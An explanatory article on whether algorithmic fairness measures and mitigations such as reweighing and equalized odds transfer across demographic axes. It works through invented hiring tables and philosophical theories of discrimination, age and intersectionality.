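# Whether fairness methods built for one demographic axis work for others

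## Fairness measures, mitigations and three kinds of reuse

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of computer science that studies how automated decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a place on a treatment programme, affect different groups of people. Most of its literature is recent. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 164 papers that treat fairness as a property of software, 152 of them published since 2017. The field produces measures of how unequally a system treats groups and methods for reducing that inequality. Researchers developed most of these for race or gender, then applied them to age, disability, religion and other characteristics by changing one variable.

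The habit is visible in how papers set up their mathematics. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, a comparison of methods for reducing bias, write "let A be a protected attribute", with A = 1 for the privileged group and A = 0 for the unprivileged one. Every formula that follows works for any A. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, quotes a very similar sentence from earlier surveys and asks whether it matters if A is race, gender, age or disability. Wang thinks it often does, and wants researchers to give explicit reasons when they apply a method built for one attribute to another, which the notation doesn't require them to do.

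An axis is a dimension of identity, such as race, gender, age or disability. A group is one category within an axis, such as women or people over 60. A fairness measure is a number or test for how differently a system treats groups, and a mitigation is a procedure that changes data, a model or its outputs to reduce a measured difference. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) define measures and mitigations in much the same way. They add that protected attributes, such as race, gender, caste and religion, depend on the application.

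### Three measures and one hiring table

Three measures turn up again and again. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), which covers 95 studies, counts 26 that use average odds difference or a close relative, 25 that use statistical parity difference and 24 that use equal opportunity difference. Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision and Y = 1 for a person who merits one. Then:

Statistical parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

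Equal opportunity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Average odds difference = ½ × [(P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)) + (P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1))]

Statistical parity difference compares how often the two groups get the favourable decision, regardless of who deserves it. Equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison among deserving people only. Average odds difference averages the gap among deserving people and the gap among undeserving people. Zero means no difference, and a negative value means the unprivileged group does worse.

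Suppose a firm has 200 applicants, 100 of whom could do the job well, and hires 84. The invented figures below break down the same 200 people by race and, separately, by age.

| Group | Applicants | Hired | Qualified | Qualified and hired | Unqualified and hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 120 | 60 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Black | 80 | 24 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Under 40 | 100 | 44 | 40 | 32 | 12 |
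| 40 and over | 100 | 40 | 60 | 36 | 4 |

For race, the statistical parity difference is 24/80 − 60/120, or 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. The equal opportunity difference is 20/40 − 48/60, or 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30. Among unqualified applicants, the gap is 4/40 − 12/60 = −0.10, so the average odds difference is −0.20.

The same formulas work for age with the numbers in the bottom two rows. Statistical parity difference is 0.40 − 0.44 = −0.04, and equal opportunity difference is 36/60 − 32/40 = −0.20. An auditor who looked only at hiring rates would call the firm nearly fair on age, even though it hired 60% of qualified older applicants and 80% of qualified younger ones.

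A person still has to decide where to split the axis and which side to treat as privileged, and for age neither choice is obvious. The table splits age at 40 because, as Wang notes, the main American law on age discrimination in employment protects people above that age. According to *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023), users of German Credit, one of the field's standard datasets, split age at 25 and treat the younger group as disadvantaged. Even for sex, the privileged group varies by dataset. Men are privileged in German Credit and in the Adult income data, but disadvantaged in COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records.

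These choices affect the sign of the result, which some authors discard. Li and colleagues report absolute values, so a reader of their figures cannot tell which group was disadvantaged. Bellamy and colleagues' toolkit keeps the sign, but opposite differences can then cancel out in the average odds difference. If the unprivileged group's hiring rate is 10 percentage points lower among qualified applicants and 10 points higher among unqualified ones, the signed average is zero.

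### Reweighing, step by step

Reweighing is the mitigation that the 2025 mapping found its studies mentioning most often. Kamiran and Calders described it in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012). The idea is to leave every record as it stands and change how much each one counts when a model learns from the data. Each person gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

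where the label is the outcome the model learns to predict. The top of the fraction is how common that combination of group and label would be if the two had nothing to do with each other. The bottom is how common it actually is.

Say the firm wants to train a screening model on its past decisions, with "hired" as the label. It hired 42% of all applicants. If race had made no difference, it would have hired 42% of the 80 Black applicants, or 33.6 people. It hired 24, so each of those 24 gets a weight of 33.6/24 = 1.40. The weights for the remaining cells are calculated the same way.

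| Group | Weight if hired | Weight if not hired |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50.4/60 = 0.84 | 69.6/60 = 1.16 |
| Black | 33.6/24 = 1.40 | 46.4/56 = 0.83 |
| Under 40 | 42/44 = 0.95 | 58/56 = 1.04 |
| 40 and over | 42/40 = 1.05 | 58/60 = 0.97 |

Weighting by race gives both groups a hiring rate of exactly 42% in the training data. The firm then trains its model as usual. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigations, states that the method requires a model that can use weights.

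The age weights stay close to 1 because the two age groups had almost the same hiring rate. A model trained with them would learn nearly the same pattern as before, and the 20-point gap among qualified applicants would probably remain. The procedure ran correctly on both axes, but only one had a substantial gap in hiring rates to correct.

The weights change again if the firm trains on "qualified" instead of "hired". Every race weight is 1, because half of each racial group is qualified. But 60% of older applicants are qualified, against 40% of younger ones, and reweighing removes this association from the training data by giving qualified older applicants a weight of 50/60 = 0.83 and qualified younger ones a weight of 50/40 = 1.25. The mitigation now pushes the model towards underrating older applicants.

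In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage reweighing can do. They generated 3,000 artificial medical datasets in which one group made up either a fifth or half of the patients and its rate of a condition was lower than, equal to or higher than the other group's. They then trained models with and without reweighing. The damage was greatest when a minority had the condition more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%). Reweighing raised that minority's rate of missed cases by 6 percentage points, or roughly 82 more missed patients for every 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the groups' miss rates shrank, but about three quarters of the reduction came from the increase in the minority's miss rate. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a team tracking only accuracy would not have noticed the harm. The pattern held across six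 types of model.

The simulations assume that the recorded diagnoses are right, and the direction of the effect depends on this assumption. Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression as their example. If a minority has a higher rate of it and doctors record it accurately, reweighing hides cases. If doctors screen the minority less, its recorded rate is too low, and reweighing may partly correct it. Someone who knows only that the axis is race cannot tell which situation applies. The exact size of the effect depends on the rates used in the simulations, but the mechanism follows from the formula for the weights.

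### Where mitigations act, and the toolkits that package them

Reweighing acts on the data before training. Other methods, such as adversarial debiasing, act during training. Adversarial debiasing trains the main model against an opposing model to weaken the link between its predictions and people's groups. A third family, which includes reject option classification, adjusts the outputs of a trained model without changing the model itself. Reject option classification changes the decisions for people close to the cut-off. The 2025 mapping assigns 33 of its 95 studies to the data stage, 30 to training and 45 to the stage after training, with some studies in more than one. The last category is broad because it includes any study that works on a finished model.

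All three families are available off the shelf. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), the IBM toolkit that Bellamy and colleagues introduced, started with more than 71 measures and nine mitigations behind a common interface. Its documentation lists two inputs for reweighing, a description of the unprivileged groups and one of the privileged groups. To switch from race to age, a programmer edits those two descriptions. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) found 62 public code repositories devoted to fairness, 20 of them actively maintained.

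This generality has a benefit. Wang points out that whether anyone makes a measurement often depends on how easy it is, so adding a neglected axis such as disability to an existing pipeline may bring it more attention than waiting for a purpose-built one. But the ease of applying a pipeline to a new axis is weak evidence that its output means the same thing there.

### Three things that people call transfer

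When researchers say that a fairness method "transfers" or "generalises" to another axis, they can mean quite different things.

Reuse of the procedure means running the same measure or mitigation again on a different axis, as with the hiring table. Most experiments on mitigations take this form. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) notes that most existing methods handle each protected attribute individually, and it does the same, using eight pairings of a dataset and an attribute, such as Adult-Sex and Adult-Race. Li and colleagues use six pairings, only one of which, Credit-Age, concerns age. A good result on Credit-Age shows that a method can find and shrink an age gap when someone supplies age labels and applies the method to age.

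Reusing test items means taking questions, word lists or scales written about one group and applying them to another. Wang describes a well-known benchmark for language models built from 16 stereotypes, including that women should not be in science and engineering and that Asians are bad at driving. To enlarge the test, its makers paired every stereotype with every group. This produced the sentence "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which matches no common stereotype and may contradict one. It is hard to say what a score computed from such sentences measures.

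Spillover is the effect, good or bad, that a mitigation aimed at one axis has on another axis it did not target. The hiring table can produce it with a little more detail. Suppose the applicants divide as follows:

| Group | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| White, under 40 | 50 | 28 |
| White, 40 and over | 70 | 32 |
| Black, under 40 | 50 | 16 |
| Black, 40 and over | 30 | 8 |

With the earlier race weights applied, the hiring rate is 46% for applicants under 40 and 38% for those aged 40 and over. Correcting for race has doubled the age gap in the training data, from 4 points to 8, because the weights make successful white applicants count for less, and 32 of the 40 successful older applicants are white.

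The result is the opposite if 50 of the 80 Black applicants are 40 or over, 16 of those 50 are hired, and all the totals by race and by age stay the same. The same race weights then bring both age groups to about 42%. Spillover here depends on how race and age overlap among the applicants, which can't be determined from the separate totals for each axis.

Evidence about one kind of reuse therefore doesn't settle whether the others work. A mitigation that works for race, and for age when rerun with age labels, may still harm older people when a firm applies it only to race. An experiment that considers one attribute at a time cannot detect this. A successful rerun also doesn't make a badly translated test valid, because a mitigation can lower a score that never measured the new group's situation. A nonsensical questionnaire item about one group doesn't rule out comparing that group's hiring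 rates with another's.

### Which axes the research covers

Most fairness research covers only a few demographic axes. Soremekun and colleagues found that age, race and gender together accounted for about 72.5% of the works in their survey, and 79.5% with country added. They put this down to convenience, since the three attributes are already columns in popular tabular datasets and a column with few possible values is easy to manipulate.

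A newer review, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025), found a stronger focus on gender in 189 papers on bias in AI, published in four leading venues over ten years. The table compares its figures with Soremekun and colleagues' counts for the software engineering community.

| Axis | Soremekun and colleagues: papers | Ghosh and Wilson: papers out of 189 |
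|---|---|---|
| Gender | 24 | 151 (79.9%) |
| Race | 21 | 57 (30.2%), with ethnicity |
| Age | 15 | 39 (20.6%) |
| Religion | 2 | 36 (19.1%) |
| Country or nationality | 6 | 25 (13.2%) |
| Disability | no entry | no figure |

The two columns do not show a trend, because the surveys cover different fields. Software engineers mostly study tabular data, whereas the later review includes the main language technology conferences, where gendered pronouns make gender easy to test. A paper can also appear in several rows. Neither survey gives a figure for disability, even though Mim lists disability status among the most commonly considered protected attributes. Some work on disability exists, including a study of speech recognition for people who stutter in Ghosh and Wilson's collection. In April 2026, Li and colleagues still described sex, race and age as the three most commonly studied attributes.

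Coverage within gender is also narrow, with 138 of the 151 gender papers considering only men and women. Of all 189 papers, 58 study only gender. Ghosh and Wilson found that researchers often use gender as a stand-in for other axes because they expect methods that reduce gender bias to apply to other biases. One team they quote tests its method on gender as a "running example" and leaves other biases to future work.

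## Whether discrimination is one wrong or several

The expectation that a fairness method tested on gender will also work for race or disability is easiest to defend if sexism, racism and ableism are versions of the same wrong. Philosophers and social scientists have argued for most of a century about whether they are, mostly without algorithms in mind. Some wanted to know what makes discrimination wrong, while others wanted to know whether researchers can study it with the same tools wherever it occurs. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the other.

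### Women as a minority group

In 1951 the sociologist Helen Hacker published the article "Women as a Minority Group". American sociologists already had theories and methods for studying Black people, Jews and immigrants, and Hacker wanted to apply some of them to women. Women are not a numerical minority, but according to Wang, Hacker replied that discrimination against a group can deserve study even if the group isn't outnumbered.

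Hacker's argument was more about method than morality. *Heather McLaughlin’s Reflections on “Women as a Minority Group”* describes how Hacker asked which hypotheses about relations between groups researchers could test on men and women. Her example was that tensions might rise as women approached men's cultural standards and came to look like a threat. Sexual harassment researchers later took up this question. Some predicted that women with little power at work, such as temporary staff, would be the most frequent targets. Others predicted that women in authority would be, because they threaten men's dominance. McLaughlin reports that recent studies, including one of her own, favor the threat hypothesis. This general idea about groups was useful for understanding gender, but researchers had to test it on women to know that.

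Researchers continued to borrow ideas from the study of one group to study another. Hacker herself asked in *Homosexuals* (1971) whether gay people were a minority group. Wang describes how psychologists who had studied covert "modern racism" inspired others to study "modern sexism". The psychologists studying sexism kept the theory but wrote new measurements for it.

Some evidence suggests that prejudices against different groups have common roots. Wang cites studies in which people formed stereotypes about women and racial minorities through much the same mental processes, and in which people with sexist attitudes were also likely to hold racist and homophobic ones. A general dislike of outsiders would explain both findings. But prejudices with the same cause can still differ in content. Wang gives the example of being good at mathematics, which is a harmful stereotype about Asian people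 but doesn't cause the same harm when applied to women. A test for a general disposition to prejudice might therefore work across demographic axes where a test for particular stereotypes would fail.

Many writers use "sex" for bodily characteristics and "gender" for their social meaning. The philosopher Sally Haslanger proposes using "colour" and "race" in the same way, with "colour" covering features such as skin tone, hair texture and eye shape. Her proposal concerns how societies turn bodies into categories, and it doesn't settle how they then treat the people in each one.

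### Theories with a single principle

Philosophers who think discrimination is one wrong disagree about which wrong it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* compares their theories using the simple case of an employer who fires a woman because he dislikes women.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that the firing is wrong because of the harm it does. He gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off and don't deserve to be. Many small acts of discrimination can also add up to a large disadvantage for a group.

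Benjamin Eidelson argues that the wrong lies in how the employer decides. Respecting someone as an equal means finding out what her interests are and giving them the same weight as anyone else's. The employer gives a woman's interests less weight because of her sex, which is no reason to do so. On this view, he can wrong her even if he doesn't hate women or believe that they are inferior.

In *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination* (2020), Deborah Hellman describes discrimination as treating people differently in a way that their society understands as demeaning. Godman (2024) groups her with Eidelson, because both object to the disrespect or humiliation that unequal treatment expresses, and contrasts them with Lippert-Rasmussen.

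A variation on the firing example separates harm from disrespect. Suppose the woman soon finds a better-paid job, nobody ever learns the employer's motive, and the firing has no effect on the position of women generally. Most people still think the employer wronged her. A harm theorist can answer that he merely showed bad character, or that losing that particular job harmed her even though she ended up better off. Neither answer is entirely satisfying. Eidelson avoids this difficulty because, on his view, the employer wronged her by discounting her interests, whatever happened next.

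Eidelson's theory has more trouble with an employer who never thinks about race but requires a high school diploma in a place where Black people are less likely than white people to have one. The employer may not have given anyone's interests less weight because of race, yet the rule excludes Black applicants at a higher rate. Many automated decisions resemble the diploma rule more than the firing, so a theory of faulty deliberation explains the case that is less typical in this field.

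In *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, Arneson (2006) also proposes a single principle, though within a moral framework he says he wouldn't ultimately endorse. He suggests that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when someone treats a person differently out of unwarranted animus or prejudice against people of that person's type. The type can be anything, so refusing to hire people with large earlobes would be wrong in this way if the motive were prejudice, even with no history of mistreating them.

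### Reasons for counting several wrongs

Iris Marion Young's essay "Five Faces of Oppression" is a well-known statement of the opposite view. Young accepted that all oppressed people share a condition in an abstract sense. But in a passage Wang quotes, she denied that one could "define a single set of criteria" to describe it more specifically. Her five faces are exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Different groups experience different combinations of these, so two groups can both be oppressed without having the same complaint.

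In 1988 the psychologist Pamela Reid saw many similarities between racism and sexism, but warned that generalising too quickly from one to the other might not help anyone solve problems. Part of her evidence was that Webster's dictionary defined racism as a belief about the superiority of a race, and sexism as prejudice or discrimination based on sex. That is rather weak evidence, since dictionaries record usage. Her better argument was that men and women grow up together and share households, while race still divides many American neighbourhoods. Psychologists have found that positive contact between groups can reduce prejudice, so a programme that brings groups together has an obvious use where they live apart. It has much less to offer against sexism, which persists even though men and women already share homes.

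Charles Mills, a philosopher of race, rejected what he called the "Oppression Symmetry Thesis", the assumption that class, race and gender are on a par. In *European Spectres* (1999), he argued that Marxist theory had paid too little attention to race. *Does Race Trump Gender?* (Blog of the APA, 2017) summarises his later position that race has shaped modern societies more than other divisions have. His examples are Nazi Germany, apartheid South Africa and the old American South, where white people dominated others regardless of class or gender.

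These examples support a claim about power and history in three societies whose rulers explicitly organised them by race. They don't show that race was equally fundamental elsewhere. Even if Mills is right about causes, it isn't clear what a person measuring loan approvals should do differently. She might have reason to look at race first, or to treat a racial gap as more serious than a gender gap of the same size, but she could still calculate both gaps with the same formula.

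Sophia Moreau's theory separates the wrongs in a different way. Moreau, in *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, a chapter of her book *Faces of Inequality*, distinguishes three:

- Unfair subordination, where a practice marks people as inferior or helps to keep their social status low.
- Infringing a right to deliberative freedom, which means failing to treat someone as a person capable of deciding how to live. Moreau's example is a Muslim employee who has to work at the hour when her religion requires her to pray.
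- Denying a basic good, meaning something a person needs in order to be, and be seen as, an equal in her society. Her example is the lack of safe drinking water in remote Indigenous communities in Canada.

Any one of these failures is enough to make discrimination wrongful, and many cases involve more than one. Moreau holds that they belong together because each is a way of failing to treat someone as an equal, but she thinks this phrase explains little until one says which failures occurred.

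Hellman doubts that the wrongs stay separate. Many remote places lack things that people need, but she argues that the lack of water is discrimination because the people going without are Indigenous and live in a society that stereotypes them as dirty. The demeaning meaning then explains the wrong, and the denial of a basic good is no longer distinct from subordination. She repeats the objection in *Three ways of failing to treat others as equals*. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, similarly denies that deliberative freedom gives a distinct ground for objecting to discrimination, and Kolodny (2020), in *Discrimination, Subordination, and Pluralism*, worries about positing more wrongs than necessary. Moreau takes the difficulty seriously and, in her reply to critics, *Equality, Subordination, and Methodology in Discrimination Theory*, introduces the question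 of whether equality unifies her theory as part of one of the subject's deepest quandaries.

The objections to Moreau's sharp boundaries are fairly strong, but they don't undermine one of her cases. Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, earned his living in "dwarf-tossing" shows until the French authorities banned them. Moreau thinks the ban may have been justified, because the shows encouraged people to see those with dwarfism as objects, but that Wackenheim still has a legitimate complaint about losing his work. Hellman agrees that separating the wrongs helps here, and says she increasingly favours pluralism herself. A single score for how the ban treats people with dwarfism would have to weigh his lost job against the reduction in stigma, and readers couldn't work out either one from the score.

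### Race and sex in a just society

Another way to compare race and sex is to imagine a society without racism or sexism and ask what role each characteristic would still play. Richard Wasserstrom did this in a 1977 essay. In what he called the assimilationist ideal, skin colour and sex would matter about as much as eye colour does now. People would notice them but would not treat anyone differently because of them. Hacker had imagined something similar for gender in 1951, with no women's pages in the newspaper and an interest in cooking that varied from person to person regardless of sex.

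Wasserstrom applied the same ideal to race and sex, that each should matter no more than eye colour. He thought it would require deeper changes for sex, because so many institutions, beginning with the family, depend on the distinction between the sexes. He also considered an alternative modelled on religious tolerance, where a difference can matter a great deal to people without affecting their basic rights. Someone could reasonably want the eye-colour model for race and the religious one for sex.

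The choice affects what counts as a fair result. If race should matter no more than eye colour, almost any racial gap in a system's decisions needs explaining. Arneson, who finds this ideal attractive but doesn't think morality requires it, adds exceptions for characteristics that are real qualifications. For example, a couple looking for someone to carry a pregnancy will choose a woman. He doesn't settle how many exceptions each classification needs, but sex plausibly needs more than race.

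Wang quotes Moreau's objection that testing a theory on fictitious societies sets aside the social context in which real discrimination happens. This is a bigger problem for using Wasserstrom's society to show which kinds of treatment are demeaning today than for using it to decide what a fair system should eventually look like.

### From the number of wrongs to the number of measures

Whether discrimination is one wrong or several does not determine whether one fairness measure can work for every demographic axis. Even if it is one wrong, different axes may need different measures, and if it is several, the same measure may still work for all of them.

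Arneson's view is a counterexample to the idea that if discrimination is a single wrong, a single tool can address it on every axis. He thinks that animus and prejudice explain all intrinsically wrongful discrimination, yet he also says that age, sex, sexual orientation and other traits raise "radically separate and distinct questions of justice" that need separate remedies. On sex, he discusses how to divide paid work and childrearing fairly. On sexual orientation, he discusses who should share the costs and joys of bringing up children in a society where gay men rarely get the chance. He admits that knowing prejudice is wrong helps very little with these questions. His theory also makes the field's usual measures less important on every axis, because he holds that a policy's unequal effect on a group is not in itself a moral defect if the policy is otherwise justified.

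Hellman's principle is that discrimination is wrong because it demeans people. This leads more directly to different tools for different groups, since what counts as demeaning varies with the society and the group. Wang notes that a Black person may find it insulting to be called "articulate", while a member of another marginalised group probably wouldn't. A researcher applying the principle to both groups would therefore need a separate list of phrases for each.

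The harm theory makes it easier to use the same measures across groups, since a researcher can count lost jobs or denied loans in the same way for everyone. But Lippert-Rasmussen's version gives priority to people who are already badly off, so on this view a 10-point gap against a disadvantaged group is worse than a 10-point gap in its favour. Reporting a gap as an absolute value omits its direction, which is necessary for applying this version of the theory.

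Even if discrimination is several wrongs, each one doesn't necessarily need its own measure. A pay gap is calculated the same way, and is worth knowing about, whether it comes from contempt, employers' assumptions about motherhood or a lack of wheelchair access. The causes become important when someone has to decide what to do about the gap.

The three wrongs Moreau identifies also don't correspond to axes. People can be subordinated because of their race, sex, disability or age, and one group can suffer all three wrongs at once. If her theory supports having several measures, it supports one for each wrong rather than one for each axis. For every axis, an auditor might count who receives a basic good and separately check whether the system describes people in degrading terms.

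In *Moreau on Discrimination* (2020), Lippert-Rasmussen says he can't see clearly what those who think discrimination is one wrong and those who think it is several disagree about, or what difference it makes. He points out that his own theory, which Moreau regards as having a single principle, contains three basic ingredients (welfare, priority for the worse off, and desert), while Moreau's three wrongs share the idea of failing to treat people as equals. If a theory can be called unified or plural depending on how one describes it, a software team can't use that label to decide whether to reuse a measure.

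### Age and complete lives

The notation with A = 0 and A = 1 looks most doubtful for age, because people move from one value to the other. Everyone who lives long enough is young and later old, so treating the young and the old unequally at one moment can amount to treating people equally over their whole lives.

Suppose a firm hires 60% of its qualified applicants under 40 and 40% of those aged 40 and over, and keeps this up for decades. An auditor will find an equal opportunity difference of −0.20 in any year, but everyone who applies once before turning 40 and once after can expect one job on average. If the firm instead hires 60% of qualified white applicants and 40% of qualified Black applicants, a white person who applies twice can expect 1.2 jobs and a Black person 0.8. The auditor will find the same annual difference in both cases, although only the racial gap leaves one group with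 fewer jobs over a lifetime.

Norman Daniels developed this argument in the 1980s, in work on health care for the old. He treated the question as one of prudence, asking how a sensible person would spread a fair share of resources over the stages of her own life. Spending less on her at 90 than at 30 needn't wrong her if the arrangement makes her life as a whole go better.

Arneson reasons similarly about jobs. Older people in well-paid posts are often among the better-off members of society, and they may hold positions that younger and poorer people could fill. He thinks it could be fair to make surgeons retire at a fixed age, or to move them to less demanding, lower-paid medical work. He doesn't want to make everyone retire at 50, since they would then live for decades on the labour of others who are worse off "according to a lifetime measure". He offers these as illustrations, not worked-out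 policies.

The argument depends on the rule staying in place, because changing it creates inequality between people born at different times. If the firm hired 50% of all qualified applicants until this year, someone who has already turned 40 had a 50% chance in youth and now has a 40% chance, for an expected total of 0.9 jobs. People starting out today can expect 1.0. If the firm drops the rule in twenty years, those who were young under it will have had a 60% chance and then a 50% chance, for a total of 1.1. The argument also depends on everyone having a similar chance of reaching old age. Where life expectancy differs by race or class, an age rule such as a benefit reserved for people over 70 can produce a racial or class gap.

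Dennis McKerlie raised a more basic objection, arguing that equality over complete lives would permit very large inequalities between people alive at the same time, as long as they eventually changed places. Having been happy at 30 is little comfort to someone now neglected in a nursing home. Juliana Bidadanure adds that people of different ages should be able to relate to one another as equals. A society that ridicules or infantilises its old people does something objectionable even if everyone is eventually treated the same way.

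The two sides would want different things from a parity measure. An auditor who cares about complete lives would follow people born in the same years and add up what each cohort receives. A single year of hiring records isn't enough for this, because it compares 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds who began their careers under different conditions. An auditor who cares about equality now can use a single year of data, but it will miss some of what McKerlie and Bidadanure worry about and flag things they don't mind. For example, a medical chatbot could recommend identical treatments to a woman of 75 and a woman of 35, for a parity difference of zero, while addressing the older woman like a small child. Discounted bus fares for pensioners, on the other hand, produce a large parity difference without demeaning anyone.

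The complete-lives argument is a convincing reason not to equate a 20-point age gap with a 20-point racial gap, but it is a weak defence of any particular employer. The employer usually hasn't promised to keep the rule for forty years, and the opportunities other firms gave a 58-year-old when she was 30 don't compensate her for this employer's rejection. Running the formula on age is a reasonable way to find gaps that deserve attention, but deciding whether a gap is unfair takes information that an audit on race would not need.

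### Groups on more than one axis

If A can stand for race or gender, it can apparently also stand for a combination such as Black women. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989, gave reasons to doubt that this is enough. Black women face distinct harms that are not simply racism and sexism added together.

Part of the problem is arithmetical. If a firm has 50 applicants in each of four groups and hires 20 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 20 Black women, the hiring rate is 50% for each race and each gender. There is parity on both axes, but only 40% of Black women are hired, compared with 60% of white women. Running the same measure on the four combined groups reveals the gap, so substitution solves this part of the problem.

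Wang argues that racism against Black women can differ in kind from racism against Black men, and that a method general enough to suit every axis and every combination will pick up only what they all have in common. Someone who studies racism towards women specifically can use questions that would make no sense for race in general. She draws on Althea Smith and Abigail Stewart, who argued in 1983 that the assumption of parallel processes had hidden differences between groups, perhaps because researchers compared only some of the groups. They suggested keeping the earlier findings as hypotheses to test under a broader range of conditions.

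Some common techniques mix demographic axes even when researchers want to study only one. Many studies signal race through a first name, but first names usually also signal gender, so there is no neutral "Black name" for studying race alone. Names can't be used this way to study disability, although Wang says reviewers have asked her to extend a name-based analysis to it.

Kathryn Gines criticised Mills for writing that "race generally trumps gender", which she thought played down the power that nonwhite men hold over nonwhite women. As the Blog of the APA reports, Mills replied that he meant only that white men and white women unite against nonwhite people as a group, and that he had never denied domination within that group. But he refused to treat all the axes as always shaping one another equally, since he thought this would hide the leading role of race in the societies he discussed.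 Both philosophers give reasons against treating race and gender as interchangeable, but Mills's view would lead a researcher to study race first, while Gines's would lead them to start with the people affected by both racism and sexism.

### Wang's demand for justification

Wang concludes that applying a method from one axis to another "requires explicit justification", but she doesn't propose a separate science for each axis. She says she spends more time on differences because machine learning researchers have neglected them, and that this shouldn't suggest that differences outnumber similarities. She gives measuring pay gaps as an example of a procedure that may work well for any group.

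Some of the differences she lists affect even simple calculations. Age changes predictably, gender can change unpredictably, and race usually stays the same but may depend on who is asking and where, so labels go out of date at different rates. Sorting Americans into Black and white leaves out about 11% of them, while sorting them into men and women leaves out 1 to 2%. The people left out also need to be counted differently. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups may be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. A researcher might assume that half of a workforce should be women almost anywhere, but the expected share of American Indians and Alaska Natives depends on location, since they make up around 3% of the United States population and 22% of Alaska's.

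How much justification someone needs depends on their purpose. A researcher who wants to show that a supposedly objective model discriminates can use one axis or pool results from several. A company checking whether it complies with the law has to look at the legally protected attributes, which the law doesn't treat all alike.

Wang works through the example of a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra in English. She asks what could go wrong for each group instead of testing every available group for equal treatment.

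| Axis | What Wang would check |
|---|---|
| Gender | The tutor treats students the same whatever their gender, and the content of its word problems doesn't vary with gender |
| Race | The tutor doesn't treat students differently because of race, but may adapt problems to their culture and language |
| Age | Material is suitable for adolescents, and the tutor doesn't infantilise adult learners |
| Learning ability | The tutor suits students with different abilities, drawing on existing research in education |

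Research on mathematics teaching has found that culturally and linguistically relevant word problems can make a difference to learning. A test that penalised every difference in output between students of different races would count such adaptation as bias. For gender, Wang thinks that sameness may be the right aim. A difference in output of the same size could therefore be a sign of bias if it is between genders but of good teaching if it is between races. A tutor could still guess a student's culture from her race and get it wrong, which is presumably why Wang names culture and language as the reasons for adapting, and race only as something correlated with them.

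Wang considers learning ability the most relevant axis for this product, though it isn't a standard column in fairness datasets. She also suggests that a team might leave out sexual orientation and marital status. Choosing axes to suit the purpose of the test can keep the list short, which is part of her answer to a common complaint about intersectionality, that the number of combined groups grows until each contains almost nobody. Crenshaw made her original case with only two races and two genders.

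Deciding in advance which axes are relevant can also exclude one that matters. If the families in a tutor's algebra word problems always consist of a husband, a wife and their children, that might well matter to a student with two mothers. A crude test across every axis might find this, but a team that had already decided sexual orientation was irrelevant would not look for it.

The main worry about asking researchers to justify extending a measure is that, under time pressure, the requirement could discourage the measurements that are missing. A researcher who wants to extend a pay-gap measure to disability has to write a justification, whereas one who ignores disability does not. Wang recognises the value of easy extension. She quotes Harlan Hahn, a disability scholar, who wrote that disabled people had not yet fully refuted the presumption that biological inferiority explains their low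 status. Measuring their pay gap in the same way as women's would help to present it as a matter of discrimination.

The worry is much weaker if the demand for reasons applies mainly to conclusions. Running an existing measure on a neglected group takes little effort, and an unexpected gap is worth knowing about even before anyone can explain it. A claim that the gap is unfair, or that the absence of a gap shows the system is fair, needs an argument about that particular group. Wang's wording is stricter, but her examples mostly concern what people infer from results. The stricter version seems right for mitigations, because a correction changes the decisions people receive, and a team can't discard it as easily as a misleading number.

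## Mathematical guarantees and what they assume about an attribute

The strongest case for moving a method from one axis to another without further argument is mathematical. A theorem about an attribute A holds for race, age or blood type, as long as the attribute meets the theorem's conditions. Several of the best-known results in algorithmic fairness are theorems of this kind, and their proofs use no facts about what the groups are or how anyone treats them. But some axes meet the conditions much more easily than others.

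### Equalized odds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires a decision to be statistically independent of a person's group among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, qualified people in one group must have the same chance of a favourable decision as qualified people in the other, and the same must hold for unqualified people. The paper's method adjusts a trained model's decisions without changing the model.

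Suppose a model recommends applicants at the rates in the earlier hiring table, repeated in the "before" columns below, and the firm sees only the model's yes or no for each person. The firm can lower both rates for the younger group by rejecting some recommended applicants at random, and raise both rates for the older group by accepting some rejected applicants at random. The two groups have the same rates when the firm keeps 25 of every 32 recommendations for younger applicants and accepts one in 16 of the older applicants whom the model rejected.

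| Group | Qualified hired, before | Unqualified hired, before | Qualified hired, after | Unqualified hired, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 80% | 20% | 62.5% | 15.6% |
| 40 and over | 60% | 10% | 62.5% | 15.6% |

If a wrong hire is considered as bad as a wrong rejection, no other adjustment of these recommendations satisfies equalized odds with fewer errors. The same algebra applies to race: the firm would keep 20 out of 31 recommendations for white applicants and accept one in 31 of the rejected Black applicants.

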